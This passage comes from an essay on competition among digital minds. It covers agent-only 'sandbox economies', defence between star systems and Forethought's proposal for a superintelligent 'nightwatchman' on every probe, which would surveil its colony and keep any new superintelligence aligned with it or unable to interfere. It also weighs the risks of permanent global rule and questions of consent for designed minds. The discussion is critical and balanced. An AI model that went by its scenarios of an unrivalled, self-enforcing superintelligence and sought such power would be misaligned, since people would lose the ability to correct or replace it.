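A smaller agreement would cover only the markets in which AI agents trade. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, call such a market a "sandbox economy". They ask whether people designed it or it emerged on its own, and how easily money and goods can cross between it and the human economy. They think the world is drifting towards an unplanned agent economy with few barriers between it and the human economy, which could spread financial crises and worsen inequality. They would prefer people to design these markets,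 and their suggestions include auctions that divide resources fairly among people's agents and "mission economies" that direct agents towards a shared goal.

iLands, where people pay for tokens with ordinary money, has a very open border. If tokens could not buy anything outside the platform, a crash in their price would do less damage elsewhere, and agents could not use them to bid up the price of farmland. But an agent's owner could still sell what it made for dollars and buy the farmland instead. The agents would also draw on the same electricity as everyone else. A completely closed market would avoid these leaks, but then nobody outside could benefit from the agents' work.

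A border does not protect the values of the digital minds inside it. The digital musician would lose ground to its tireless rival just as quickly in a closed market, unless the designers also limited copying or paid for free time. Separation is therefore better suited to protecting human incomes than music among digital minds.

### Defence without a central power

Before ships could reach them, the people of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean kept a way of life that farmers had displaced almost everywhere else. Assadi treats the ocean as their advantage in defence. Distance might also protect communities in space, and in tens of billions of years the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from one another completely. He is unsure whether technology will eventually favour defence, and whether people would sacrifice enough now to still hold territory by then.

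If a star system with secure borders let its inhabitants copy themselves freely, competition among them could still reduce them to subsistence. Each community would need its own limits on copying, though it could choose them without worrying that a neighbour would overtake it.

The research organisation Forethought argues that defence also fails to prevent some harms. A star system that nobody can conquer could still waste resources in a race to claim new territory, create enormous amounts of suffering, or perhaps trigger the vacuum decay mentioned earlier. Neighbours might learn of these harms millions of years too late. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) therefore proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent AI to enforce a short list of rules. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which does little except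 prevent violence and theft and enforce contracts.

The nightwatchman would always be more powerful than anyone else in its colony. It would watch large industrial sites, check how people used their computers, and ensure that any new superintelligence was either on its side or unable to interfere with it. It would let probes leave only if they carried their own nightwatchman and followed rules against wasteful racing. It might also collect taxes for shared projects, and could enforce contracts between distant systems if both parties wanted it to. The inhabitants would govern themselves in other matters.

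Forethought acknowledges that the rules could be wrong and people could be stuck with them, but if the rules were easy to change, rogues might change them too. If every nightwatchman had the same design, one fault could endanger all the colonies at once, but varied designs would make it more likely that at least one was faulty. Some people would regard the surveillance as an unacceptable loss of freedom. Forethought says it would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the nightwatchman would enforce only its narrow rules.

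The proposal solves less of the competition problem than it seems to. It would slow a destructive race between colonies and stop locusts from taking what others own. But its rules don't cover copying within a colony, so a system full of contented workers with no free time wouldn't break them.

### Tyranny and permanent mistakes

Any power strong enough to hold back competition could use that strength for other purposes. Assadi quotes Caplan's argument that a worldwide totalitarian state could be unusually stable. Its rulers would see no better-run country to envy or copy, and could let the economy stagnate without falling behind anyone. They could even follow the rule "Avoid all change", which is much easier than working out which changes threaten them. Bostrom acknowledges that an oppressive regime might become global and permanent, and separates his argument for a singleton from the question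 of what to promote today.

He replies that a singleton could be minimal and allow a great variety of lives, stepping in only when something threatened its constitution. But this gives no reason to expect that the singleton we got would be a good one.

Time limits offer more protection. Forethought suggests that nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once all reachable star systems were settled and, ideally, too far apart to affect one another. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes a similar AI to keep the peace between countries on Earth. The major powers could amend its duties or retire it by consensus, and its rules would not name those powers, in case they no longer mattered a century later. One commenter added that enforced peace might reduce the pressure on states to compete economically. Another pointed out that countries now bargain knowing that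 war is the last resort, so a ban on war would require deciding what happens when talks fail, especially over unclaimed space.

The danger of fixing mistaken values also depends on what the rules cover. To subsidise eudaemonic minds, someone must decide whether prayer, chess or a private language counts as valuable, and a mistake could shape the population for ever. A cap on how fast anyone may copy minds requires no such judgement. It would protect activities such as music less effectively, since savers' wealth could still grow faster than spenders', but it would do less harm if the people who set it were poor judges of what is valuable. Bostrom and Shulman similarly advise against making many specific permanent choices early, particularly ones that could remove the wish to reverse them.

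### Control over digital minds

Even a well-meaning global power would have to answer Hanson's warnings about enslaving digital minds and leaving harmful norms uncorrected.

The charge of slavery fits some of these arrangements better than others. A digital worker under a copying quota could still own property, change jobs and refuse work. Shulman and Bostrom propose testing such a rule by asking whether it would also apply to humans who could duplicate themselves, and a copying quota presumably would. The charge is harder to answer when designers build minds to support human privileges. Shulman and Bostrom reply that whoever builds a digital mind has to give it some preferences, and that these need not conflict with one another, as they might in a child pushed into the family business. But a mind's acceptance of its position doesn't show that the position is fair if the mind was designed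 to accept it. Shulman and Bostrom concede that consent is not enough, since one unusually compliant mind could copy itself into a huge exploited underclass. Fairer arrangements would let digital minds help write and amend the rules, but would limit how many votes a family of copies could cast.

Hanson's worry about culture is partly about decay. Assadi cites his observation that organisms, firms, legal systems and software all seem to decay with age, so a world government with no rivals might get steadily worse at governing. Competition would resume if that government collapsed, but otherwise there would be nobody to replace it.

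A global power could deliberately keep some competition, just as countries let firms compete for customers but forbid them to destroy each other's property. It might let thousands of regions try different customs and let minds move between them, taking their copying permits with them. Regions with miserable customs would then lose people without anyone conquering or starving them. Hanson could answer that people might flock to pleasant regions where too few children are born, which is the norm he most wants corrected. Low fertility is a problem for humans but a smaller one for digital minds, because a region where nobody made copies could keep its population for as long as its hardware worked.
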